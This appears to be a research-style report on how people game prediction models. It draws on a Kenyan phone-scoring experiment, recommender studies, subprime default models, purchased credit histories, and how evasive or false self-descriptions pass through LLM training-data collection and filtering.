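The equation's assumptions were fairly accurate. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, although people responded less to penalties. Paying for one behaviour occasionally changed another. For instance, people who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. But most of these side effects were too small or too uncertain to measure, so the researchers left them out of the robust model.

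Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th. Technical skill explained little of this difference, as people who described their skills as advanced found it only about 9% easier on average. A developer therefore couldn't remove most of the distortion by adjusting for an obvious characteristic such as computer literacy.

In an online appendix to their published article, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report a cheaper way to estimate how hard each behaviour is to fake. They asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The correlation between the predicted and measured difficulty was only 0.30. Even so, in a simulation for income, a model trained on the predicted difficulty achieved about four fifths of the improvement gained from using the measured difficulty.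 For the reasoning score, using the predictions brought no improvement.

### Training a model to expect gaming

The robust model chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β × [natural behaviour + γβ/c])²,

where y is the payment a person ought to receive and α is a fixed amount. The weight β appears twice because it determines both the payment and the behaviour that people adopt to get it. A larger β uses more of the information in a behaviour but also gives people more reason to change it.

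For income, the standard model added about 0.63¢ for each call made and 0.07¢ for each text received, and subtracted 0.40¢ for each text sent. By the equation above, that penalty should lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035). The robust model cut the penalty to 0.11¢, which should reduce sent texts by only about three a week. It kept most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change, and replaced received texts with a penalty on evening texts.

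The next table shows the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error) across all targets, which also included marital status, technical skills and number of friends.

| Model | Rule hidden | Rule revealed | Increase from $3.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 9.3% |

Revealing the rule thus raised the standard model's error by 23%. Switching to the robust model at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%. Both percentages are relative to the standard model's error when the rule was hidden. The robust model's error was 11% higher with its rule revealed than with it hidden. The 2026 appendix gives the same four dollar amounts. An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put the robust model's increase at about 8%.

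With the rule revealed, the difference between the two models is statistically significant across all targets (p = 0.021) but not for income alone, where each group had fewer than 100 weekly observations. The 23% figure is less certain. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the analysis without people they had earlier paid to change the same behaviours. The robust model still had a lower error than the standard model when the rule was public ($4.11 against $4.68). But the standard model's error was higher when the rule was hidden, at $5.12 (standard error 45 cents). The researchers had also favoured targets for which the two models differed clearly, so gaming might do less harm to predictions for a typical target.

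The models predicted some targets poorly even before people gamed them. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or reasoning scores. For reasoning, the ideal payment was $10 to everyone above the median and nothing to everyone else. Paying everybody $5 would therefore give an error of $5, and the standard model's expected error before any gaming was $4.97. Language models can infer far more from a long posting history, so a similar percentage increase in their errors would lose more useful information.

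Much of the robust model's advantage came from allowing for differences in people's gaming ability. When Björkegren and colleagues removed those differences from their model of behaviour, it predicted which revealed rules would work well no better than a model that assumed nobody would react. This supports Frankel and Kartik's conclusion that the damage comes from people responding unevenly.

### Retraining instead of planning ahead

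Developers often respond to gaming by retraining the model on the affected data. Björkegren and colleagues used their estimates of participants' behaviour to simulate this for income and reasoning. After about four rounds, retraining brought the standard model close to the robust one, but further rounds made it worse again. The decline was small for income, but for reasoning the model eventually performed worse than if it had never been retrained.

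An invented example with three behaviours shows how a developer could miss such a failure. Half of the simulated people, chosen at random, found gaming ten times as easy as the others did. In each of the first four rounds, the new model fitted its training data well, with an average squared error below 2. Once people reacted to the model, the error rose to between about 1,500 and 4,200. The weights swung back and forth, as in the "tenfoot" case, and were still swinging after 1,000 rounds. The robust model had an error of about 7 both in training and in use.

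The researchers chose these numbers to make gaming very harmful, so the size of the failure means little. The gap between performance in training and in use matters more, because a developer who tests each model only on its training data will see a good fit every time, even when all the labels are correct.

Another common response is to leave out the behaviours that are easiest to change, much as a language model might ignore what writers say about themselves. In the researchers' simulations, this made the rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because the excluded behaviours still carried useful information. Excluding too many behaviours could leave a model with no useful information.

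### Guessing at a hidden rule

When participants could not see the rule, they often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. The standard income model rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. People who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners made about 5 fewer calls a week than in control weeks and sent about 12 more texts. Those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four average changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the same pattern appears across the other targets. With a hidden rule, 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when the rule was public.

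When the rule was hidden, 21.1% of the estimated changes were statistically significant in the wrong direction and 14.0% in the right one. That is far more than chance would normally produce, so people were not simply acting at random. Some participants may have shared mistaken ideas about how rich or clever people use their phones. Timing may also have contributed, since the complex weeks ran from November to January and most control weeks came earlier.

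These guesses did little harm to the standard model. Its error was $3.78 when the rule was hidden, close to the $3.66 that Björkegren and colleagues had expected if nobody changed their behaviour. But participants had only a week for each challenge, and the target sometimes changed from one week to the next. A determined person with months to experiment, like the man with 30 SIM cards, could learn much more.

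Most people who worry about AI profiling are in a position closer to that of participants in the hidden condition. If they guess as badly as the Kenyan participants did, their changes will mostly add noise to later training data and leave the strongest cues in place. For example, Dana could remove every mention of the Humber Bridge but keep writing "tenfoot".

Bad guesses could still affect later models if many people made the same one. Suppose writers wrongly believe that models recognise older people by their full stops. Writers over 50 might then avoid full stops, and a later model could learn an association between age and punctuation that no earlier profiler used.

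Feedback would improve people's guesses. The calculator in the Kenyan app let participants try out behaviours before acting, much as a writer can test a draft on a chatbot. A profiler that lists the posts behind each inference, like the one Khan and colleagues built, would give the writer more information. However, neither would reveal the exact weights, and a draft that works against one model may not work against another. The Kenyan experiment can't show how much such a tool helps by itself, because participants who got the calculator also saw the formula.

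### Listeners who want better recommendations

The Kenyan participants wanted the app to guess a particular answer, whether or not it was true. Users of a recommender system usually want it to learn their tastes, but wanting this can also give them a reason to change their behaviour.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) distinguish naive users from strategic ones. A naive user responds to each song in the way she enjoys most now. A strategic user also considers how her response will affect later recommendations, and chooses the behaviour she expects to give her the most enjoyment in total. For example, playing a guilty-pleasure song might be worth 1 point to her now, but she thinks it will lead to four similar recommendations, each worth half a point less to her than what she would otherwise hear. Playing it would leave her 1 point worse off overall,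 so she skips a song she likes, and a system that treats her as naive infers that she dislikes it.

Cen and colleagues tested two hypotheses with 750 participants and a music player they had built themselves:

1. People change their behaviour according to how they think the algorithm learns their preferences.
2. People change their behaviour if they expect it to affect their own future recommendations.

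The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end of the study. They told the others that their behaviour would be used to study musical preferences, and did not mention recommendations. Everyone first listened as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second session, each participant received one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The researchers controlled which songs the player offered, so differences in what the algorithm recommended could not cause differences in behaviour.

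The results supported both hypotheses. Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The descriptions also affected how much listening time varied from song to song. Expecting personal recommendations changed almost every behaviour the researchers measured. Older participants also adapted, though one might expect them to be less aware of algorithms.

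People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, and an instruction that mentions likes could prompt them to click "like". Cen and colleagues argue that this was not the main cause, partly because the promise of recommendations had its own effect. A request to cooperate would have applied equally to both groups. The experiment does not show how long the effect lasts once people stop thinking about the description they read.

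In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they already did such things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want to see too much of it later. Others used a browser's private mode, kept separate accounts for different moods or disguised their preferences to avoid being "pigeonholed". The last group most resembles people who evade AI profiling, although they were protecting the quality of their recommendations as well as their privacy.

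These habits can mislead a model in different ways. If one person has a quiet account for work and a loud one for exercise, both contain honest behaviour, but a system that treats them as two people will miss how that person's tastes go together. If users suddenly double their likes because a news story has explained the algorithm, a model trained on earlier data may overestimate how much they enjoy everything. A user who presses "like" to help the system is not trying to deceive it, but the click no longer means what it did. More deliberate use of the button could make likes more informative once the platform has retrained its model.

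### Applying the results to text

A developer could, in principle, measure in the same way how hard it is for people to change what they write. It could recruit writers whose details it had verified, offer a random group of them money if a profiler guessed a particular false home town, and compare their posts with the other writers' posts. Writers offered the money would probably change their stated town at once and change their dialect less. A robust profiler would then give less weight to stated towns and more to dialect.

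However, the Kenyan method does not justify ignoring claims. Typing a false town takes almost no effort, so c is close to zero and the equation predicts a huge shift. But the shift also depends on the reward, β, which was the same for every Kenyan participant facing a given rule. On a gardening forum, most people gain nothing by lying about where they live, while a few have a strong motive to. A model that discounted every stated town as if everyone had a strong motive to lie would discard a lot of true information. If a reader can't tell the two groups apart, differences in motive cause the same kind of trouble as differences in gaming ability.

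The reward in Kenya also had a clear direction, but no single β describes someone like Dana, who wants only to be misread. The recommender experiment is no easier to apply to such a person, because its participants mostly wanted the algorithm to profile them accurately.

Text also has far more features than the Kenyan formulas, which used at most three. A language model has no fixed weight for "tenfoot" that a developer could lower. The word's meaning depends on the rest of the post, and a quotation from a dialect dictionary is weak evidence of where the writer lives. Changing one detail often requires changing others. For example, if Dana claims to be 58, she has to adjust the year she left school. The researchers could ignore most such connections between phone behaviours, but anyone modelling evasive writing probably could not.

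A model may be able to use evasion itself as evidence. In other simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that gaming can improve predictions when people's ability to game is related to the outcome. Their robust model then gave more weight to the behaviours that people manipulated. Similarly, if young people were much more likely to use software that disguises their age, a profiler that detected the software's style could use it as evidence of youth. It could learn this only from examples labelled with the writers' true ages.

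The Kenyan researchers had labels of this kind because they recorded incomes and test scores before they offered anyone money for a particular result. Participants reported their own incomes but could not later change those reports to match their phone use. A profiler trained on forum tags has no such protection. If the Kenyan participants had been able to raise their recorded incomes whenever they made more calls, the standard model would have appeared to work well.

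## Records of deployed systems: credit, recommendation and hiring

Lenders label each loan by whether it was repaid, and borrowers can't easily alter that label. Lenders' records therefore show what happens to a prediction model when behaviour changes but the true outcome is still learned, though often late. In the best-documented case, it was the lenders who changed their behaviour.

### The subprime default model

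Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) that lenders securitized rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Instead of keeping these loans, lenders sold investors the right to the payments from large pools of them. Rajan, Seru and Vig argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009) that this shift changed what a borrower's credit score meant.

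They distinguish two kinds of information. Hard information is anything an outsider can verify, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Soft information is what a loan officer might find out by looking further, for example that an applicant may soon lose his job or that an appraiser has inflated the price of the house. Collecting soft information takes time, but a lender who keeps the loan bears the cost of a default, so the effort can be worthwhile. Investors can't verify soft information and won't pay extra for it, so a lender who expects to sell nearly every loan has little reason to collect it.

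Suppose 100 applicants all have a credit score of 600. Eighty of them have a 10% chance of defaulting, and the other 20 have a 60% chance. A careful lender spots the 20 and turns them away, so 10% of its loans default. A lender who looks only at the score accepts everyone, and 20% of its loans default. A model fitted to the first lender's loans will predict half the second lender's defaults, even though every score is accurate. Something similar happens when writers from Hull start saying they are from Bristol, because the statement is the same but a different group of people is now making it.

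Interest rates support this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in subprime borrowers' rates in 1997, and 50% by 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, fastest at low scores, where soft information should matter most. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), adds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

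To test the effect on predictions, Rajan and colleagues built a model similar to one that the rating agency Standard & Poor's used. They fitted it to predict default within 24 months, using about 267,500 loans from 1997–2000, when securitization was less common. They then applied the model, unchanged, to later loans. The last two columns of the table come from a second test, in which they refitted the model for each year on all earlier loans. Low-documentation borrowers had not fully proved their income and assets.

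| Year of loan | Actual defaults | Predicted by the 1997–2000 model | Shortfall (points) | Shortfall after refitting, low documentation | Shortfall after refitting, full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 14.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
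| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 25.5 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

Between 2001 and 2004 the predicted default rate halved, while the actual rate fell by only about an eighth. Borrowers' recorded credit quality improved, with the average credit score rising from 611 to 639. The model's errors were largest for the borrowers for whom soft information matters most. Among loans from 2006, the model underestimated defaults by about a third less when credit scores were 70 points higher.

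As a check, the researchers ran the same kind of test within the earlier period, on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000. The shortfall was just under one percentage point in both years, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Labels that arrive two years late

Refitting cut the shortfall across all loans from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006. But no lender could have done this well at the time, because the refitted model for 2006 used the outcomes of loans made up to the end of 2005, and the last of those outcomes were not complete until the end of 2007. A lender who refitted its model on 1 January 2006 would have had full two-year records only for loans made before 2004.

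Rajan and colleagues warn that adding more years of history can make a model worse, because it mixes loans from periods when the same score meant different things. In the earlier calculation for language models, however, an old archive slowed the spread of distorted text. The same archive can have both effects. Posts from before people began to evade profilers are still good evidence that "tenfoot" is a Hull word, but they would make a model too likely to accept the claims of people who now say they come from Bristol.

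Standard & Poor's changed its model in November 2007, after the value of subprime securities had collapsed. It raised predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% and relied less on the credit score. In language-model terms, the industry had let the distortion into its models for years before giving the affected feature less weight.

The rating agencies do not seem to have allowed for the problem earlier. The safest securities, rated AAA, had a cushion of riskier ones that would take losses first. If the agencies had foreseen the extra defaults, the pools with the largest prediction errors should have had the thickest cushions. Rajan and colleagues found almost no such relationship in the 2005 and 2006 pools they examined.

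### The dispute over the cause

Falling house prices in the same period could also have caused defaults that the model missed. Rajan and colleagues therefore gave the refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. The shortfall dropped from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006. For loans made from 2001 to 2004, it hardly changed.

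They also considered whether borrowers had manipulated their credit scores. If so, scores should have dropped soon after people got their loans, especially among low-scoring borrowers and those with little documentation, the groups for which the model did worst. In a separate dataset, such drops were more common among high-scoring borrowers and about equally common at both levels of documentation.

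Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, object that default models also fail without private securitization. They used millions of mortgages of all kinds, not just subprime ones, made between 2004 and 2016. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in every year, which gave 169 combinations. For each one, they calculated

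error = 100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults.

A model fitted to loans for house purchases in 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults for 2007. One fitted to 2007 loans predicted too many for every other year, from 12% too many for 2008 to 363% too many for 2015. Private securitization almost disappeared after 2008, yet a model fitted to 2009 loans still predicted 42% too many defaults for 2015, even when the researchers supplied later house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates.

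Kiefer and Mayock propose that the link between what a lender knows when making a loan and whether the borrower later defaults changes with the economy. Someone who borrows the full price of a house can sell it and repay the loan if prices rise, but owes more than the house is worth if they fall. In the 2007 data, borrowing nearly the full price raised the probability of default by about 18 percentage points compared with borrowing less than 60% of it. In the 2016 data on house purchases, the difference was 0.9 points.

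This is a good reason not to treat a failing model as proof that securitization changed lenders' behaviour, but it is a weaker rebuttal of Rajan and colleagues' whole case. Kiefer and Mayock's data begin in 2004, so they can't explain the shortfalls for 2001–2003, when house prices were rising. Some of their large percentage errors are also small in absolute terms. Only 1.4% of the 2015 purchase loans defaulted, so overpredicting by 42% means predicting about 2%. Lenders' behaviour also changed after 2008, when they became much stricter about whom they accepted.

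The gap between low- and full-documentation loans is harder to explain by the economy alone. The two kinds of loan were concentrated in many of the same neighbourhoods, and the gap remained after Rajan and colleagues allowed for house prices. If cheaper funding had led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers, they would have charged those borrowers more, and interest rates would have spread out instead of converging.

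Changes in lending behaviour therefore probably caused part of the failure, but far less than the full 25.5-point shortfall for 2006. The 6.1 points left after refitting and allowing for house prices are a better estimate, though still a rough one. Refitting had already removed some of the effect of lenders' behaviour, while other economic shocks, such as job losses, may account for some of what was left.

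A developer of a profiler would face the same ambiguity. If stated ages began to match other evidence less well, writers might be lying more, different people might have joined the forum, or younger people might have started to write in ways that used to be typical of older people. The developer would need a different correction in each case.

Kiefer and Mayock repeated their tests with a random forest, a more flexible algorithm that combines the votes of many decision trees and can capture complicated relationships. Its predictions for other years were usually worse than those of the ordinary statistical model. Training on loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made the ordinary model more stable but did little for the random forest. The ordinary model's gain in stability appears to conflict with Rajan and colleagues' warning about long histories. A long history may help when old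 conditions return, as they do over an economic cycle, but not when behaviour has changed permanently.

### What borrowers said about themselves

Low-documentation loans also gave borrowers a chance to lie. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more mortgage applicants reported assets just above a round number than just below it, a sign that some were lying.

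If applicants report their incomes honestly, the number of applicants should not jump at a round figure. Suppose 100 applicants report incomes between $95,000 and $100,000, and 150 report incomes between $100,000 and $105,000. If the two groups should be about equal, roughly 25 people have overstated their income to get above $100,000. This comparison estimates how many applicants lied, but it can't identify which ones.

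In the repayment records Garmaise studied, 20% of borrowers on average fell behind on their payments, but those who reported assets above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to do so. When nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. A model trained with outcome labels can learn that a claim meant to show wealth predicts missed payments, and use the lie as evidence, much as a profiler might learn to recognize the style of software that disguises people's ages.

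A developer without outcome labels could still look for such jumps. If far more forum members gave their age as 18 than as 17 or 19, some of them would probably be lying to get past an age limit. The developer would then have reason to trust that answer less, but still wouldn't know how old the liars were. This method would also miss someone like Dana, whose claim to be 58 doesn't get past any age limit.

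*Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* attributes most of the additional risk of low-documentation loans before the financial crisis to borrowers who could have proved their income but chose not to. It also finds that these borrowers were more likely to exaggerate their income. This complicates Rajan and colleagues' account, because some of the model's extra error on low-documentation loans may have come from borrowers' choices as well as lenders' neglect.

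New regulations later nearly eliminated low-documentation loans. Lenders stopped accepting claims without proof, rather than estimating how much people exaggerated. This works for mortgages because applicants want the money enough to produce payslips, but a gardening forum would lose most of its members if it required proof of their home towns.

False information can also enter loan data after the borrower has applied. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found that the firms selling mortgages to investors had misstated the borrower's share in the house for 7–14% of loans. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. The misstatements probably arose late in the chain of sales, so careful checks on applicants by the lender would not have prevented them.

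### Borrowed credit histories

Borrowers can also raise a credit score without saying anything false. In the United States, a cardholder can add another person to an account as an authorized user, who may spend on the card but isn't liable for the debt. The account's history, including any years before they joined, then appears on that person's credit record.

The practice has a legitimate purpose. Until the 1970s, credit bureaus often recorded a couple's joint account only under the husband's name, which left many married women without a credit history. Federal rules now require lenders to report a spouse's use of an account and to consider it. But lenders generally don't tell the bureaus which authorized users are spouses, so scoring companies can't distinguish them from other authorized users. In 2007, companies began selling places on strangers' accounts, which gave buyers the account's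 history but no card.

In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) estimated how much a buyer could gain. They took 232,467 credit records from 2003 and built a scoring model that imitated commercial ones, whose scores ranged from 0 to 100 and showed a person's rank in the population. They then added to each record an old account with a high limit, a balance of $1 and a perfect payment history.

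The average score rose by 6.9 points. For people whose own oldest account was less than two years old, it rose by 22.4 points, from a starting average of 37.9. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up a category, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent late payments did. The trick works best when the model has little data about a person. By the same logic, a false claim should mislead a profiler most when the writer has posted only a few times.

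Scoring companies responded by giving these accounts less weight. According to LendingTree, a loan-comparison company, the firm behind the widely used FICO score first said it would ignore authorized users. It reversed this decision in 2008 because of concerns that doing so might break the law protecting spouses. Its next formula, FICO 8, kept the accounts but made them count for less. A rival, VantageScore, leaves them out.

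Leaving out authorized-user accounts reduces accuracy only slightly on average. Avery and colleagues refitted their credit-scoring model without these accounts and tested it on how people handled newly opened accounts over the following 18 months. A standard measure of how well the score separates good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with few accounts or a short credit history. Scores also fell by an average of four to five points for authorized users in these groups, compared with 0.3 points for all authorized users.

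These records date from before companies started selling access, so most of the accounts presumably reflected real family ties. The test therefore measures what a scorer loses by discarding mostly honest information, and can't show how much accuracy it would gain by removing purchased histories.

Discounting has not ended the distortion. Money (2026) reports on a study of 16 years of credit records by researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Young adults who had been authorized users on a relative's card started with credit scores about 30 points higher than others their age (people in their twenties average around 680 on the usual scale). They were also 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage.

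People who inherited credit history from their families were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had the same initial score without such help. For those who inherited the longest histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. These effects are small compared with the errors in the subprime market, and most of the families were presumably trying to help their children, not to deceive a lender.

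After a few years, the inflated scores fell to a level that better matched how these people handled their own debts, because each borrower had built up a payment record. By then, some already had the mortgage. The next group of 21-year-olds starts with the same advantage, and about 16% of people that age are now authorized users, nearly twice the share in 2010.

Dana's posts, by contrast, will never produce anything like a missed payment to settle whether she is 58.

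### Reviews, playlists and job applications

Review sites, music services and hiring software have weaker labels than lenders do. How well they could recover from distortion depends on the information they receive after making a recommendation or a choice.

Suppose a product has 50 honest reviews averaging three stars, and its seller buys 50 five-star reviews. The average rises to four. If 200 more honest customers then give it three stars on average, the rating falls to 3.3. Honest reviews gradually dilute the false ones if the seller stops buying more, but the site would have to identify and delete the false reviews to bring the average back to three. Product returns are closer to an outcome label and usually come within weeks, though people return things for many reasons.

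A music service can get evidence faster. If its recommender treats songs that share a playlist as similar, a group of fans can promote a song by adding it to hundreds of popular playlists. A model trained only on playlists would learn the false connection. A model also trained on skips could correct it soon after listeners outside the group began hearing the song and skipping it. Skips are an imperfect label too, because people change how they listen when they expect it to affect later recommendations, as Cen and colleagues found in an experiment.

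Outcomes take longer to observe in hiring. An employer may need months to find out whether a new employee is good at the job, and it never finds out about the people it rejected. If hiring software is trained on recruiters' past decisions instead, its labels record the recruiters' judgments rather than job performance, so it will count wording that impressed them as a sign of ability, whether or not it is one.

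Applicants adapt to such systems. In the experiments on the AI assessment effect, people described themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to judge them. Suppose a hiring program favours applicants who call themselves analytical, and this description once predicted good work. As applicants learn what the program favours, more of them use the description and it becomes less informative. But if the program passes only applicants who use it, the employer will have no records of new employees who didn't use it to compare with those who did. The average quality of new staff may fall without any sign that the description is the cause. An employer could restore the comparison by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the program would have rejected, and hiring some of them.

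## Tracing distorted text into training corpora

Lenders' records include later outcomes that can expose a lie, but most of the text that developers collect for language models does not. What a later model learns from evasive writing depends first on how much of that writing enters the training corpus, the text the model learns from. It can enter through public posts or through conversations that AI companies keep.

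### Public posts

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public forums and blogs among the sources of its training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained each general-purpose model on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the company's own crawler, GPTBot, among the sources of that model's text. OpenAI gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, and it released the model in the EU on 3 September 2026. If Dana gave her false age on the forum in April 2026, a new model could have learned from her post within five months.

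New text takes longer to reach other models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. Google based later models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, on Gemini 3 Pro, though it may update them with newer data.

Dana has no setting that keeps crawlers away from her posts, but the forum's owner can list unwanted crawlers in robots.txt, a file of instructions that OpenAI and Google both say their crawlers follow. The file covers only the forum's own pages, so crawlers could still collect a copy of the thread from another site.

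Developers also obtain text through agreements. Reddit agreed in 2024 to give Google and OpenAI access to its posts. OpenAI's summary mentions partnerships that may include non-public archives and metadata. Metadata could make some lies easier to find. If a forum's archive included the birth date each member gave at sign-up, a developer could compare it with what the member wrote later, although this wouldn't catch members who gave the same false date both times.

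### Chats and opt-outs

Law professor Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default. The table shows how this works at four companies. It draws on OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, Google's help page on Gemini activity, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and Meta's page on its training data.

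| Company | Does it train on consumer chats by default? | How users can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, for adults | Switch off "Keep Activity" |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Disputed, because users must make a choice | Switch off "Help Improve our AI models" under Privacy |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Depends on where they live |

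In August 2025, Anthropic introduced a setting that controls whether it can train on a user's chats. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users choose when they sign up, and existing users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic describes this as users allowing it to train on their chats. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) calls it an opt-out, because the new privacy policy permits training unless the user disables the setting.

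Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on conversations with its AI features. Meta's *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* explains that people in Europe and the UK can object through a form. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta allowed opt-outs only in Europe and Brazil but promised not to train on chats users had deleted.

Opting out doesn't always keep a conversation out of training. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a similar exception, under which feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also allows training on conversations that users have rated. Suppose someone who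 has opted out falsely tells a chatbot she is 58, gets useless pension advice and clicks thumbs down. The false age may then enter the training data along with her rating.

Opting out also has little effect on earlier conversations. OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations from training. Anthropic stops using stored chats in future training runs, but those chats remain in models it has already trained or begun to train. In the UK survey by Malki and colleagues, 54% of participants understood that a model would keep what it had already learned from them. Another 36% thought opting out would remove what it had learned, and 10% thought opting out would have no effect. People who believe opting out does nothing have more reason to disguise what they write.

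Google's users also lose some convenience if they turn Keep Activity off, because Gemini then keeps conversations for only 72 hours and loses access to Gmail, Maps and several other services. Christakis argues that this pushes people to leave the setting on even if they would rather not contribute their chats. Some may then protect themselves by changing what they write, which chatbots even recommend. When Christakis asked the five chatbots whether an unpublished academic idea could leak to other users, all of them called the risk very or extremely low and then suggested precautions, such as referring to the idea as "Concept X".

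### How filters treat evasive text

Before training, developers usually remove some personal data, duplicates and low-quality text, and many add text written by other models. They publish few details, so outsiders have to infer how each step affects evasive writing from what that step is designed to detect.

**Removing personal data.** Apple says it filters out items such as social security and credit card numbers, according to a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *Training Large Language Models on the Public Web* (2024). Software can recognise such numbers by their format, but a filter of this kind would keep "I'm 58 and from Bristol", which has no such format and identifies nobody. OpenAI also excludes sites that collect personal information about many people, but acknowledges in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that some personal information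 may remain.

A stricter filter could delete every stated age and home town. It would remove Dana's lies, but also the honest statements that connect "tenfoot" with Hull. A new model would then have to learn the connection from other text, such as a dialect dictionary or a local newspaper.

Protecting users' privacy can also make lies harder to detect. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats from the user's ID before using them, and filters or obscures sensitive details. Suppose Dana tells Claude that she is 31 in one conversation and 58 in another. Anyone who knew both claims came from the same account would realise at least one was false. Without the ID, they look like honest statements from two people.

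Removing duplicates works well against lies that people copy from one another. Suppose 500 people paste the same false biography into their profiles, while another 500 each write an honest one. Half of the biographies are false, but after the developer removes duplicates, only one in 501 is. If software words each false biography differently, a filter that looks for matching text will keep all 500. The filter would also keep Dana's posts, because she wrote them herself.

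Removing duplicates can make a corpus less accurate too. If honest members of the forum end every post with the line "Gardening in Hull", a filter that deletes repeated lines will remove most of these true statements but keep a lie that someone tells once in the middle of a post.

Developers often filter web pages for quality using a classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. It might detect spam, broken sentences or pages with little content, but it can't detect that a fluent biography is false because it has no record of the writer's life.

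The filter may therefore remove clumsy evasion and keep skilful evasion. It could well reject posts that are full of random characters or end in the meaningless strings that Yan and colleagues' tool adds to confuse a profiler. Text that a language model has rewritten is usually tidy and would probably pass. If a classifier also gives dialect and informal writing low scores, rewritten posts will be more likely to pass than honest posts written in those styles.

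Suppose 900 honest posts contain dialect, and software has rewritten another 100 to suggest a false home town. If a quality filter keeps 60% of the honest posts and 90% of the rewritten ones, 540 honest and 90 rewritten posts remain. The share of misleading posts rises from 10% to about 14%, though the developer was only trying to improve the text. These pass rates are invented, and the share would fall if the filter kept natural writing at a higher rate.

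**Adding text from other models.** OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Google used Gemini 3 models in the same way. Neither company's summary describes rewriting forum posts. If a developer did rewrite them, the result would depend on the instructions. A model told to make Dana's post clearer would probably keep her false age and home town but might replace "tenfoot" with "alley", much as software that writes false profiles would.

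Synthetic text could also help. OpenAI uses it for subjects and languages where data are scarce. An older model that learned about Hull dialect before anyone began hiding it could write new examples that use "tenfoot" correctly. Those examples would preserve the old association, including any mistakes in it.

### Gaps and errors

Opting out and lying both make a corpus less representative, but in different ways. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and mention their jobs. They include 200 nurses, 120 of whom work nights, and 100 teachers, none of whom do. Sixty of the night nurses worry that an employer might identify them. These nurses can opt out, or they can claim to be teachers while still complaining about their night shifts.

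| | Nurses in the corpus | Nurses who work nights | Teachers in the corpus | Teachers who work nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes honestly | 200 | 60% | 100 | 0% |
| 60 night nurses opt out | 140 | 43% | 100 | 0% |
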